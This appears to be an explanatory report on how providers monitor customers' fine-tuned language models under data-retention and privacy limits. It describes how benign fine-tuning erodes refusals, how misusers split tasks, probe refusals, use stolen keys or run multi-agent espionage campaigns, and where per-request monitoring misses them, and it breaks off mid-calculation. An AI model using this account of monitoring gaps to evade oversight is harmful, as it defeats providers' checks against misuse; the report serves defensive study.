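# Monitoring Enterprise Fine-Tuned Models Under Privacy, Data-Retention and Cost Limits

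## What does a provider monitor when it serves a customer's fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples to teach it a particular task, format or vocabulary. Businesses use it because training a large language model from scratch costs far more than most can afford, while hundreds of good examples may be enough to teach an existing model how a firm drafts its claims letters or labels its support tickets. Often the business uploads its examples to a hosting company, which trains and runs the customised model on its own machines and gives the business access over the internet.

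The provider is the company that hosts the fine-tuned model, whether or not it also trained the original (base) model. The customer is the business whose fine-tuned model it hosts. The end users are the people who type into the finished product, and they may be the customer's staff or the general public.

Providers want to know when someone uses a model in ways their terms forbid. They also have reason to watch the model's own behaviour, because fine-tuning can change more than the customer intended. Checking requests and responses while a model is in use is called inference-time monitoring (inference means running a trained model). It is separate from inspecting the training data and from testing the model before release.

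This checking is difficult with a fine-tuned model. The prompts, files and responses that pass through the service (the customer content) may be patient letters or unreleased source code, and the contract may bar the provider from keeping them or letting its staff read them. The training examples are also confidential, so the provider may not know what the model is supposed to do. Every check uses computing power or someone's time, and checks may be needed on every request to every customised model.

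### How an adapter changes a model

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers, called matrices. The entries of these matrices are the model's weights. A layer with matrix W receives a list x, which represents a piece of the text, and computes Wx. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every such matrix, so the provider has a second complete copy of the model to store and run.

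Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper method. It leaves W alone and trains a correction that sits beside it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Whoever sets up the training chooses r, which is called the rank. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same shape as W, so the two can be added. At rank 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W. At rank r they hold 8,192 × r numbers, so they would be as large as W only at rank 2,048.

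This saving limits the kind of change that training can make. A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 to 4,096 outputs, so the correction can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. That seems to be enough for many business tasks. Microsoft uses LoRA in Foundry, its AI hosting service, and claims that it causes no significant loss of performance. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the method as replacing the original matrix with a lower-rank approximation, which is slightly imprecise because W stays whole and only the change to it has low rank. Google offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning for some models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends LoRA for reducing cost and for small datasets, but says full fine-tuning has higher potential quality.

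An adapter consists of pairs of small matrices, one pair for each large matrix that the training adapts. A provider can keep one copy of the base model in memory and attach a different adapter for each customer, which makes it practical to serve many customised models at once.

A 0.8% adapter can change all 16.8 million effective weights, because BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and in general none of its entries is zero. The 0.8% figure measures storage, and it gives a provider no reason to assume that the adapted model still behaves like the base model the provider tested.

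A customer can fine-tune a model with little data and need not settle on a single final version. Microsoft's service accepts training jobs with as few as 10 examples, though the company warns that so few will barely affect the responses. It suggests starting with 50 well-made examples and calls hundreds or thousands the best practice. Customers can supply model answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), or a grading program that scores the model's attempts (reinforcement fine-tuning). When a job ends, the customer can deploy any of the three most recent snapshots, and a fine-tuned version of an OpenAI model can be fine-tuned again. The provider therefore usually has to monitor a series of versions, each slightly different from the last.

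### One request, followed through the pipeline

An insurer might fine-tune a model on Microsoft's Foundry to summarise claims. Foundry is a good example because Microsoft publishes an unusually full account of what happens to such a model's traffic. Google's service provides a comparison.

Before a fine-tuned model receives its first request, Microsoft runs a safety evaluation that scores it for potentially harmful responses. The service logs only whether the model is deployable. This testing ends when the model goes live.

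When a claims handler pastes in a claimant's letter and asks for a summary, a content filter scores the prompt for several types of harmful content and compares the scores with configured thresholds. If the prompt passes, the base model and the insurer's adapter together generate a response, which the filter also scores. Microsoft applies this filtering to both base and fine-tuned models. The checks are synchronous, meaning they run while the service processes the request, and the model itself stores nothing from the exchange.

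A separate system, abuse monitoring, looks for content or behaviour that recurs. For example, forty similar odd prompts from a claims handler in one afternoon might be significant even if a single one would not be. When Microsoft's algorithms detect signs of such patterns, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. By default, another AI model reviews the sample, and Microsoft states that this automated review does not store the content. Under an earlier edition of Microsoft's terms, from 2025, human reviewers step in when the automated review falls short of a confidence threshold in a complicated case, or when it is unavailable.

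Human review requires stored content, which the provider keeps in an abuse-monitoring log, a record of traffic used to detect and investigate misuse. Microsoft separates this log by customer resource and stores it in the customer's geography. Its reviewers can open only material that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern. They retrieve it by request number, from secured workstations, after a manager approves access.

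At the enforcement stage, Microsoft may slow or suspend the customer's access. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google's staff may first ask the customer in writing for an explanation, and may suspend or terminate access if the behaviour continues or is severe. Google also orders the earlier steps differently. For its ordinary models, it runs automated classifiers first and logs prompts only where they raise suspicion, while for certain more powerful models it logs far more. These terms cover Google's generative AI services in general and have no separate provision for tuned models.

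Enforcement is awkward when the customer resells the model or builds a product on it, because the provider's contract is with the customer but the person misusing the model may be one end user among thousands. Suspending the whole account punishes everyone. Google made a partial remedy generally available for Gemini requests on 11 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The customer can attach an anonymised identifier for each end user, so that Google can trace a violation to that user instead of acting against the whole project.

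The steps differ in what the provider has to keep in order to carry them out:

| Step | Can it run on the live request alone? | What the provider must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Yes | Nothing |
| Generation | Yes | Nothing |
| Output check | Yes | Nothing |
| Log entry | No | Customer content, or only metadata such as times and token counts |
| Automated review | Yes, if it runs when the request comes in | Content, if it runs later or compares many exchanges |
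| Human review | No | The flagged prompts and responses |
| Enforcement | Yes, for blocking one response | A record of past findings, for acting against an account |

The automated review row matters most to a customer with strict privacy terms. Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of content storage and human review, an arrangement called modified abuse monitoring. Automated review can still check their prompts and responses as they are processed. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. Detecting recurring abuse presumably requires a record of earlier findings, but that record could be a count of flags with no customer content.

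### Why a safe base model does not guarantee a safe adapter

Companies that train base models also train them to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are learned behaviour, spread through the same kind of weights that an adapter corrects, so a customer's fine-tuning can change them. Fine-tuning rewards the model for doing the customer's task well, and nothing in that reward protects the refusals unless someone adds examples or constraints to preserve them.

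*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) was an early demonstration that harmless, general-purpose training data can partly undo a model's safety training, so the risk isn't limited to malicious customers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) collects several later results. In one, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and the model became less safe. In another, researchers concluded that the most damaging harmless examples tended to be lists, bullet points and mathematical formats. This is a concern for business use because a good deal of corporate training data presumably looks like that.

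More recent work has found a larger effect, at least in the worst cases. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take sound as well as text, using four harmless datasets and two safety benchmarks. Fine-tuning on harmless audio raised the jailbreak success rate (JSR), roughly the share of harmful requests a model goes along with, from single digits to as high as 87.12%.

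The 87% figure is the maximum across the experiments, and it comes from data that the researchers had filtered to select harmless examples in close proximity to harmful ones. An insurer's claims letters are not selected that way, so the figure is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast for a typical customer. The study also found that the kind of proximity that mattered most depended on the design of the model's audio encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers. If that holds more widely, a provider could not use the same rule to spot risky but harmless data for every base model it offers.

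A reviewer could read every example in a training dataset and still guess wrong about the resulting model. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites two relevant results from 2025. In work by Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned on a narrow task turned out misaligned well outside it. In work by Cloud and colleagues, training data passed on behavioural traits to which it seemed unrelated. Harmful fine-tuning can also pass an inspection of the training data, so a provider that wants to catch it has to monitor the model in use as well.

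Fine-tuning by an ordinary, honest customer can make a model less safe without anybody intending it, but existing research doesn't establish how often a commercially hosted adapter in 2026 loses a meaningful amount of safety. The evidence is thinner than the headline numbers suggest. Much of it comes from research settings where nobody ran a host's safety evaluation before deployment, and some comes from small models that are now old. Researchers have also worked on ways to limit the damage during task-specific training. A provider that cannot look at the training data has few ways to predict which customers' models will become less safe.

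Made-up numbers illustrate the consequence for monitoring. Suppose a base model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the output filter catches 80% of the harmful responses that remain. One harmful request in a hundred then produces a harmful response that gets past the filter. If fine-tuning cuts refusals to 50% and the filter still catches 80%, ten in a hundred do. Fine-tuning does not alter the filter's own weights, which is the best argument for having a filter outside the model. However, the filter may not perform equally well on a customer's specialised vocabulary, and the 80% figure assumes that it does.

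### Who hosts fine-tuned models at the end of 2026

OpenAI, whose platform made fine-tuning a matter of uploading a file, is leaving the business. Its email to customers, quoted on the company's developer forum under the heading *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, spoke of "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". OpenAI is doing this in stages:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one.
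- From 2 July 2026, the same applied to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers lose the ability to create new jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer that finished training a fine-tuned version on 6 January would have it for eight days, unless it could arrange dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team. OpenAI's *Deprecations* had already set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.

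The suggested replacement for all four January models is GPT-6 Luna, but customers cannot transfer their old customisation to it. An adapter (the BA in W + BA) is a correction to one particular set of base weights, W, and is meaningless on a different base model. The customer therefore has to train again, and any earlier safety evaluation no longer applies.

Many of these customers can keep using OpenAI's models by changing host. As of May 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini for fine-tuning in Foundry, along with open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) such as Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. At the end of that month, Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, though access was still gated. It had already promised current customers more time to train on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in *Announcing extended support for Fine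 Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on its Foundry blog. In the post, Microsoft also cited an earlier commitment to keep serving fine-tuned versions after the base model is retired, and put existing use at hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

OpenAI both trains and runs the models on its own platform. Under this arrangement, OpenAI trained the model, but Microsoft runs it and does not give OpenAI access to the customer's prompts, responses or training data. Any monitoring on the hosting side therefore falls to Microsoft, although OpenAI knows the base model best.

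Amazon sells fine-tuning through two services, Bedrock and SageMaker AI. Bedrock is the more managed one, and the list of models in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* begins with Amazon's own Nova models. For reinforcement fine-tuning, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* adds gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In March 2026, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced reinforcement fine-tuning for twelve more open-weight models, ranging in size from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to gpt-oss-120b. The customer manages no machines.

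Google has been expanding its fine-tuning services while OpenAI shrinks its own. In September 2026, Google released a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models in its cloud console. On 20 November, it made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. Customers can train the model in American or European regions and serve it from those regions or worldwide. Google also offers tuning for open models such as Llama 3.1.

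These lists lean towards small models and previous generations. Gemini 3.8 Flash is tunable in a month when Google was releasing a series of Gemini 4 models, and Microsoft's longest-supported options date from 2024 and 2025. Open-weight models make up much of the rest. A customer can download one of these, fine-tune it and run it on its own hardware, which was never possible with GPT-4o. No provider sees the requests, so a business that dislikes a provider's monitoring terms has an alternative.

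## What can a provider still check under zero data retention or an abuse-monitoring opt-out?

A business that stays with a hosting company can often negotiate what data the host keeps. One option is modified abuse monitoring, the opt-out that Microsoft offers to approved customers. Another is zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Under either arrangement, the provider's software can usually still check each request as it arrives. But the provider can store prompts and responses, or have people read them, only when the detailed terms allow it.

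### Four separate promises

A provider can promise not to train its models on a customer's data, not to store the data, not to let staff read it, or not to run automated checks on it. These promises are easy to confuse, but a provider can make any of them without the others.

The most common promise is not to train on customer data, and customers usually get it without asking. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API (the interface that connects a customer's software to a model) since 1 March 2023, unless the customer opts in. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* makes a similar promise for every model that Google manages on the platform, and Microsoft promises not to train foundation models on customer data without permission. A provider could keep all these promises while storing every prompt for a month and having an employee read it. The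 promises do limit monitoring in one way. Microsoft does not use prompts or responses to improve its content filter without consent, so the filter won't learn an insurer's vocabulary from the insurer's own traffic.

A promise not to store data applies after the provider sends the response, so a classifier can still check the prompt while the model processes it. The provider can then discard the text.

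A provider that promises no human review may still store content and have software examine it. AWS's *Data retention* includes a sample policy for organisations that accept storage for abuse detection but cannot let people read their content. An organisation that adopts this policy loses access to any model whose developer requires human review.

Providers rarely promise not to run automated checks, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's ZDR terms leave these checks in place. Mistral AI may be an exception. ConductAtlas, a website that compares AI companies' terms, quotes Mistral as exempting ZDR customers from automated abuse monitoring on its API, though this evidence is second-hand. The exemption seems to leave Mistral's other automated moderation in place.

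### Logs and application state

OpenAI stores customer content in abuse-monitoring logs, which help it enforce its usage policies. It also stores application state, which is the data a feature must save to work, such as a conversation the customer wants to resume later.

By default, OpenAI logs nearly all use of its API and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI's modified abuse monitoring removes the prompts and responses from these logs, apart from the rare image and file cases described below. ZDR does the same, and also prevents the two main text endpoints, Chat Completions and Responses, from saving conversations even when the customer requests it. (An endpoint is an address to which software sends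 one type of request.) Either arrangement requires OpenAI's approval and can cover the customer's whole organisation or a single project.

A customer could easily miss the difference between modified abuse monitoring and ZDR. The Responses endpoint saves response data for at least 30 days unless the customer's software sets the "store" parameter to false. If an insurer with modified abuse monitoring forgets to do this, its claims summaries stay out of the abuse log but are still saved in application state. Under ZDR, OpenAI treats the parameter as false even if the request sets it to true.

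ZDR still allows some short-lived storage. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it, so that later requests with the same opening run faster. When a customer runs a long task in the background, OpenAI also keeps the response data on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect the result. OpenAI does not present either kind of storage as a safety measure.

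Some customers may opt out mainly because of where they want their content stored. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for modified retention controls before they can store content outside the United States. An insurer in Frankfurt could therefore opt out of the default logging even if it had no objection to the logs.

Other hosts start from similar defaults. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* limits storage of API inputs and outputs to 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and features that store data under the customer's control. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic stores nothing under its ZDR arrangement after returning a response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic now calls this arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and excludes some features from it, including code execution.

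According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, Google may log prompts for abuse monitoring only if the customer uses its standard Google Cloud Platform Terms of Service. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default, and others can apply for an exception. If Google approves, Google Cloud stores no prompts from that account. Under its July 2025 terms, Google Cloud kept the logs for up to 30 days, though this limit may have since changed.

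On Amazon Bedrock, the customer sets the retention mode. In "none" mode, AWS writes no request or response data to durable storage. The setting applies to one region at a time, so a team that starts using a second region gets each model's default retention mode there. An administrator can prevent this with a company-wide policy that forbids every mode except "none".

### Training files and requests to the finished model

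Suppose the insurer fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's own platform with ZDR switched on. It uploads a file of old claims letters and their summaries, runs a training job, and lets its claims handlers use the fine-tuned model.

The insurer's ZDR approval does not cover the first two steps. OpenAI lists the files and fine-tuning endpoints as ineligible for ZDR and keeps their application state until the customer deletes it. ZDR still removes customer content from the abuse logs across all endpoints, so the remaining copy is the working copy of the training file. The insurer can delete this file by hand or give it an expiry date. Deleting it does not delete the fine-tuned model, which keeps whatever it learned from the letters.

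OpenAI also has a setting that lets customers share fine-tuning data with the company. It is off by default, and customers with ZDR cannot turn it on. Storing training files under ZDR therefore doesn't give OpenAI permission to train other models on them.

OpenAI keeps the training examples but discards the live exchanges. The live exchanges would be more useful for safety because they would show the finished model's behaviour directly, while the training examples are a poor guide to it.

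ZDR probably covers those live exchanges, though OpenAI neither names nor excludes requests to fine-tuned models in its endpoint list. Chat Completions and Responses are both eligible. According to Tessl, a software company that wrote about OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning, customers reach their fine-tuned models through these same two endpoints. A request to a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 should therefore get the same protection as a request to the ordinary GPT-4.1. This is an inference from how OpenAI organises its rules, so a customer handling medical or legal files would be wise to get it confirmed in writing.

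A customer can also lose the protection of ZDR by using an ineligible endpoint. One example is OpenAI's batch endpoint, which processes large jobs later. If the insurer used it to summarise ten thousand old claims overnight, OpenAI would keep the job's application state until the insurer deleted it.

Microsoft is clearer about fine-tuned models. Its data terms cover both base and fine-tuned versions of what it calls Azure Direct Models, which include the OpenAI models it hosts. Training files stay encrypted in the customer's own part of Microsoft's cloud until the customer deletes them. Other models in Microsoft's catalogue can run on what it calls managed compute, which means dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages. Unless a feature's documentation states otherwise, Microsoft may store content from preview versions of its AI features, and its employees may review whatever the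 automated systems flag. A customer that tries a new fine-tuning method before its general release may therefore have less privacy than usual.

In the June 2026 edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS said it might run classifiers on models that customers had fine-tuned in Bedrock, with no storage and no human access. By November, AWS had rewritten the page around storage rules for particular models and no longer mentioned fine-tuning. AWS still reserves a general right to use automated abuse detection, so it can probably still check fine-tuned models, but the current wording doesn't settle this.

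The November rules require storage for two groups of models. For OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS stores traffic flagged by its classifiers for up to 30 days, although eligible customers can request full ZDR. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Neither group includes the open-weight models that Bedrock customers can fine-tune, such as gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B. Customers with an adapter on one of these models therefore seem to avoid storage without having to negotiate for it.

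Google Cloud similarly turns off prompt logging by default for the open-weight models it runs as a managed service. A customer that tunes one of these models should confirm that the tuned version keeps this default.

Providers are reserving their strictest retention rules for their most capable models, while the models customers can fine-tune are mostly smaller, older or open-weight, so many fine-tuned models will be exempt from the new storage requirements. That is reasonable if the danger comes from raw capability, but less reassuring if it comes from fine-tuning, because a model like gpt-oss-20b is exempt regardless of how a customer's training changed its refusals.

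Tessl describes Bedrock as the way for businesses to fine-tune Claude. AWS's data-handling terms apply there, so Anthropic's own ZDR terms matter less. Anthropic still has some control because AWS lets it decide which Bedrock customers are eligible for ZDR on Claude models.

### The checks that keep running

Content filters work on the live request, so they still run when a customer opts out of data storage. On Microsoft's platform, the filter and the abuse-monitoring log have separate opt-outs. Any customer can adjust the severity at which the filter blocks content, but turning it partly or fully off requires separate approval from Microsoft. A customer approved for both opt-outs could have no filter and no human reviewer, although Microsoft might still run its automated abuse review.

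OpenAI's automated checks also continue under ZDR. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as evaluating each interaction on its own. When they identify a risk, OpenAI receives a safety signal that gives the type of activity but not the prompt or response. In the same post, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a newer system to extend these checks across related interactions.

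Anthropic states more explicitly that, under its ZDR agreements, it keeps the output of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. Its newest models carry a 30-day retention rule but have a temporary ZDR option. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, that option changes only how data is stored and reviewed, and live classifiers and enforcement still apply to all traffic.

OpenAI's default logs contain customer content and data derived from it, including classifier outputs. The opt-outs remove the customer content, but OpenAI does not promise to remove the derived data. Since it receives a signal under ZDR, it presumably keeps some record of flags.

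Companies other than the provider could also see such a record. In its June 2026 terms, AWS reserved the right to compile classifier metrics and share them, but not the prompts or responses, with the companies that developed the models. A base model's developer could then learn something about misuse on a platform it does not run, even if the customer expected only AWS to learn anything about its traffic. The November edition of the terms no longer mentions this sharing.

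A provider can learn quite a lot from a count of flags. If the fraud category normally fires twice a week on the insurer's account and one week fires sixty times, the provider knows something has changed. But it can't tell from the count alone whether an employee is drafting fraudulent claims or the insurer has just given the model to its fraud investigation team.

A human reviewer could usually answer that by reading a few of the flagged exchanges. Microsoft warns customers that without human review, "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate". The company gives no figure, so nobody outside it can tell how much an opt-out reduces accuracy.

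Suppose a fine-tuned model handles a million requests a month, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall (the share of harmful requests it flags) catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate (the share of harmless requests it flags) is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

Under modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft's automated review can still reduce the number of flagged cases, but human reviewers no longer see the doubtful ones, where their judgement was most useful. Microsoft must either act on weaker evidence and disrupt more honest customers, or wait for stronger evidence and miss more misuse. Specialised adapters probably produce more of these doubtful cases, though the providers have published nothing that tests this.

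### Exceptions that allow storage or human review

The best-defined exception is for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI uses a classifier to scan images and files when a customer submits them. If the classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for human review, even under ZDR or modified abuse monitoring. OpenAI says the law requires it to report apparent abuse material. AWS may block the request, store and review the flagged input or output solely to decide whether it is abuse material, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports.

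This exception should rarely affect a model that handles only text. It could matter to a children's hospital that sends clinical photographs to a fine-tuned model, because a false alarm would send a patient's picture to a reviewer at the provider, even under ZDR.

OpenAI's Safety Retention is much broader. OpenAI can withdraw a model's eligibility for ZDR or modified abuse monitoring from a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must notify the customer in writing first. After that, when the customer uses that model, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and OpenAI staff may read it. The rest of the customer's traffic keeps its existing protection.

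The advance notice lets an honest customer move its most sensitive work elsewhere before anyone can read it, but it also warns a dishonest customer. Because OpenAI applies the measure to particular models, a customer using ordinary models might switch to one that is still eligible. Switching is harder for a customer with a fine-tuned model because it would have to train again.

Microsoft, by contrast, may ask a customer it suspects of serious abuse to turn human review back on. A customer that refuses may lose the service.

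If a customer has chosen the "none" mode and calls a model that requires storage, AWS returns an error without running the model. This is the most predictable arrangement for customers with strict confidentiality duties, because AWS does not override their setting. Google is stricter about models it designates "Advanced AI" and logs all their prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

### The terms compared

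The table covers ordinary requests under each arrangement. It leaves out training files and the stricter rules for the most capable models.

| Arrangement | Content stored, and for how long | Who may read it | Live classifiers | Classifier results | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Abuse logs, up to 30 days; some features store more | OpenAI | Yes | May enter the logs | Covered, judging by the endpoint |
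| OpenAI, modified abuse monitoring | None in abuse logs; features may still store content | OpenAI staff, for suspected child abuse images | Yes | No promise to exclude them | Covered, judging by the endpoint |
| OpenAI, ZDR | None on eligible endpoints, apart from brief technical storage | OpenAI staff, for suspected child abuse images | Yes | OpenAI receives a limited signal | Covered, judging by the endpoint |
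| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring | None for abuse monitoring | No human reviewers | Yes, unless Microsoft approves switching the filter off | Can lead to limits on access | Covered, for Azure Direct Models |
| AWS, "none" mode | None | AWS, for suspected child abuse images | AWS may run them | June 2026 terms allowed sharing of metrics with model developers | Named in the June terms, absent from November's |
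| Google Cloud, approved exception | No prompts | Nobody, as no prompts remain | Probably, as the exception concerns storage | Not specified | No separate rule |
| Google Cloud, managed open models | No prompt logs by default | Nobody, as no logs exist | Not specified | Not specified | Customer should confirm |
| Anthropic, standard ZDR | None after the response, except for law or misuse | Anthropic, under those exceptions | Yes | Anthropic keeps them | Fine-tuning runs through Bedrock |

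Customers can verify little of this for themselves, though Microsoft offers one small check. Once it has turned off storage for abuse monitoring, it shows a "ContentLogging" property with the value "false" in the customer's account settings. The customer can see from this that the approval has taken effect, but is still relying on Microsoft's report about its own system.

### How responsibility passes to the customer

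A provider that gives up its logs expects the customer to take over some of the work of preventing misuse. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content. AWS holds every Bedrock customer responsible, whatever the retention mode, for what the customer and its end users put into the service and generate with it.

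The customer is in some ways better placed to watch the traffic. The insurer knows which employee sent a prompt, what that person's job is and whether it involves letters about staged car accidents. But a small company may have neither the staff nor the software to watch the traffic, even if its contract requires it to.

When Microsoft confirms abusive behaviour, it emails the customer and usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. It advises customers without human review to be ready to respond if they want to avoid an interruption. To respond, the insurer has to find the flagged exchanges, and Microsoft has no stored copy to send. If the insurer has kept no logs either, it cannot identify the employee or show that the flagged letters were innocent. A customer that removes its content from the provider's logs therefore needs some record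 of its own, which brings security and confidentiality problems.

The customer can run its own classifiers without creating another copy of the data at the provider. For example, OpenAI's moderation endpoint checks content for harmful material, and OpenAI keeps no abuse logs or application state for it. The insurer could send each prompt to this endpoint, save the result in its own systems and have a compliance officer review the serious cases.

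Providers screen who gets an opt-out. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. It may set stricter criteria for some advanced models. Larger customers are more likely to have a compliance department, so this filter is sensible but limited. Google's default exemption depends on the type of contract, which is a weaker guide to whether a customer monitors its own traffic.

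Transferring responsibility for monitoring to the customer is harder when the customer resells the model. A software company might fine-tune a model to write up medical consultations and sell it to 200 clinics, with ZDR from its host. The host holds the company responsible for how every clinic's staff use the model. If the clinics also forbid the company to store or read their notes, it cannot meet that responsibility by reading the traffic, and only staff at the clinic where a suspicious exchange happened can investigate it.

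## Which problems go unseen when each request is checked and then discarded?

A check that reads one request and keeps nothing can catch anything that looks harmful on its own, but it misses misuse that shows only across several requests. OpenAI gives this as its reason for building Private Safety Processing, and mentions people who probe its safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research.

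A live check can cover the whole conversation so far, not just the latest message. A language model keeps no record of a conversation between requests, so under ZDR the customer's software normally has to resend the earlier messages each time. The provider can run its classifier on all of that text without storing any of it, but it cannot connect separate conversations.

### The tasks that need a record

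A person can split a harmful project into parts that each look harmless. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools could detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, and on a model fine-tuned for IT support, both would look routine.

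Repeated probing is also hard to notice without a record. Anthropic describes people who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A single refusal is weak evidence of probing, because models refuse honest users too. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing a user's refused requests with one another, since a run of near-duplicates strongly suggests that someone is trying to get around the refusal. This requires the provider to keep the refused requests or something computed from them.

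Thieves can send requests under a customer's name if they steal its API key, the secret code that identifies the customer's software to the provider. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, a politically motivated hacker used stolen keys and mixed his requests in with those of their owners. To tell a thief from an owner, a provider has to compare new requests with the owner's usual ones. This may be easier with a fine-tuned model, because its owner normally uses it for one narrow job.

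AI agents, models that use other software to carry out a task in many steps, need monitoring across the whole task. Deleting a folder at step 60 may be fine unless the user said at step 20 to leave the files alone. If the customer's software has dropped the early steps to save space, the request no longer contains that instruction, and a live check cannot take it into account.

When a provider discovers a new kind of attack, it can search stored logs to find out who has already used it. If it kept no logs, it can only watch for the attack from then on. In 2025, Anthropic investigated an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets, described in its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*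 (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026).

Developers also improve classifiers by studying real mistakes. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to update its classifiers. If a classifier misses a harmful request under ZDR, the provider has no example to study, so providers will learn mostly from customers who allow storage.

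Deciding an appeal also requires evidence. Under the system OpenAI is testing, a customer investigates an alert in its own records and can choose to share relevant material. OpenAI then has to judge the case from what the customer selects, with no copy of its own to compare it with.

### An operation against roughly fifty organisations

The September report gives an example of misuse spread over many sessions. Anthropic tracked a group of Chinese-speaking operators, which it calls GTG-10007, as they targeted roughly fifty organisations in fields including education, energy, healthcare and finance, along with several government agencies. The group took bulk student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's production systems, and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

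A lead AI agent divided the work among many other agents running in parallel. The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials, progress notes and standing instructions between sessions, so each session could resume where the last had stopped. They therefore had a continuous record of the campaign, which a provider that discards each request would not have.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites this operation to illustrate what checks on individual requests can miss, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Anthropic does not explain which signals exposed the group, so the case doesn't prove that stored prompts were necessary. When the agents resumed work, their input presumably included the saved notes, and a request containing a list of stolen passwords could look suspicious by itself. The report also doesn't say that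 the group used a fine-tuned model.

### How weak signals add up

Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days (The Stack, *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*). A small calculation supports his claim.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a suspicion score. Harmless requests average 0, and requests from a harmful project average 0.5. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap heavily. To flag only 0.1% of harmless requests, the provider has to set its threshold at 3.09. About 0.5% of the harmful project's requests score above that.

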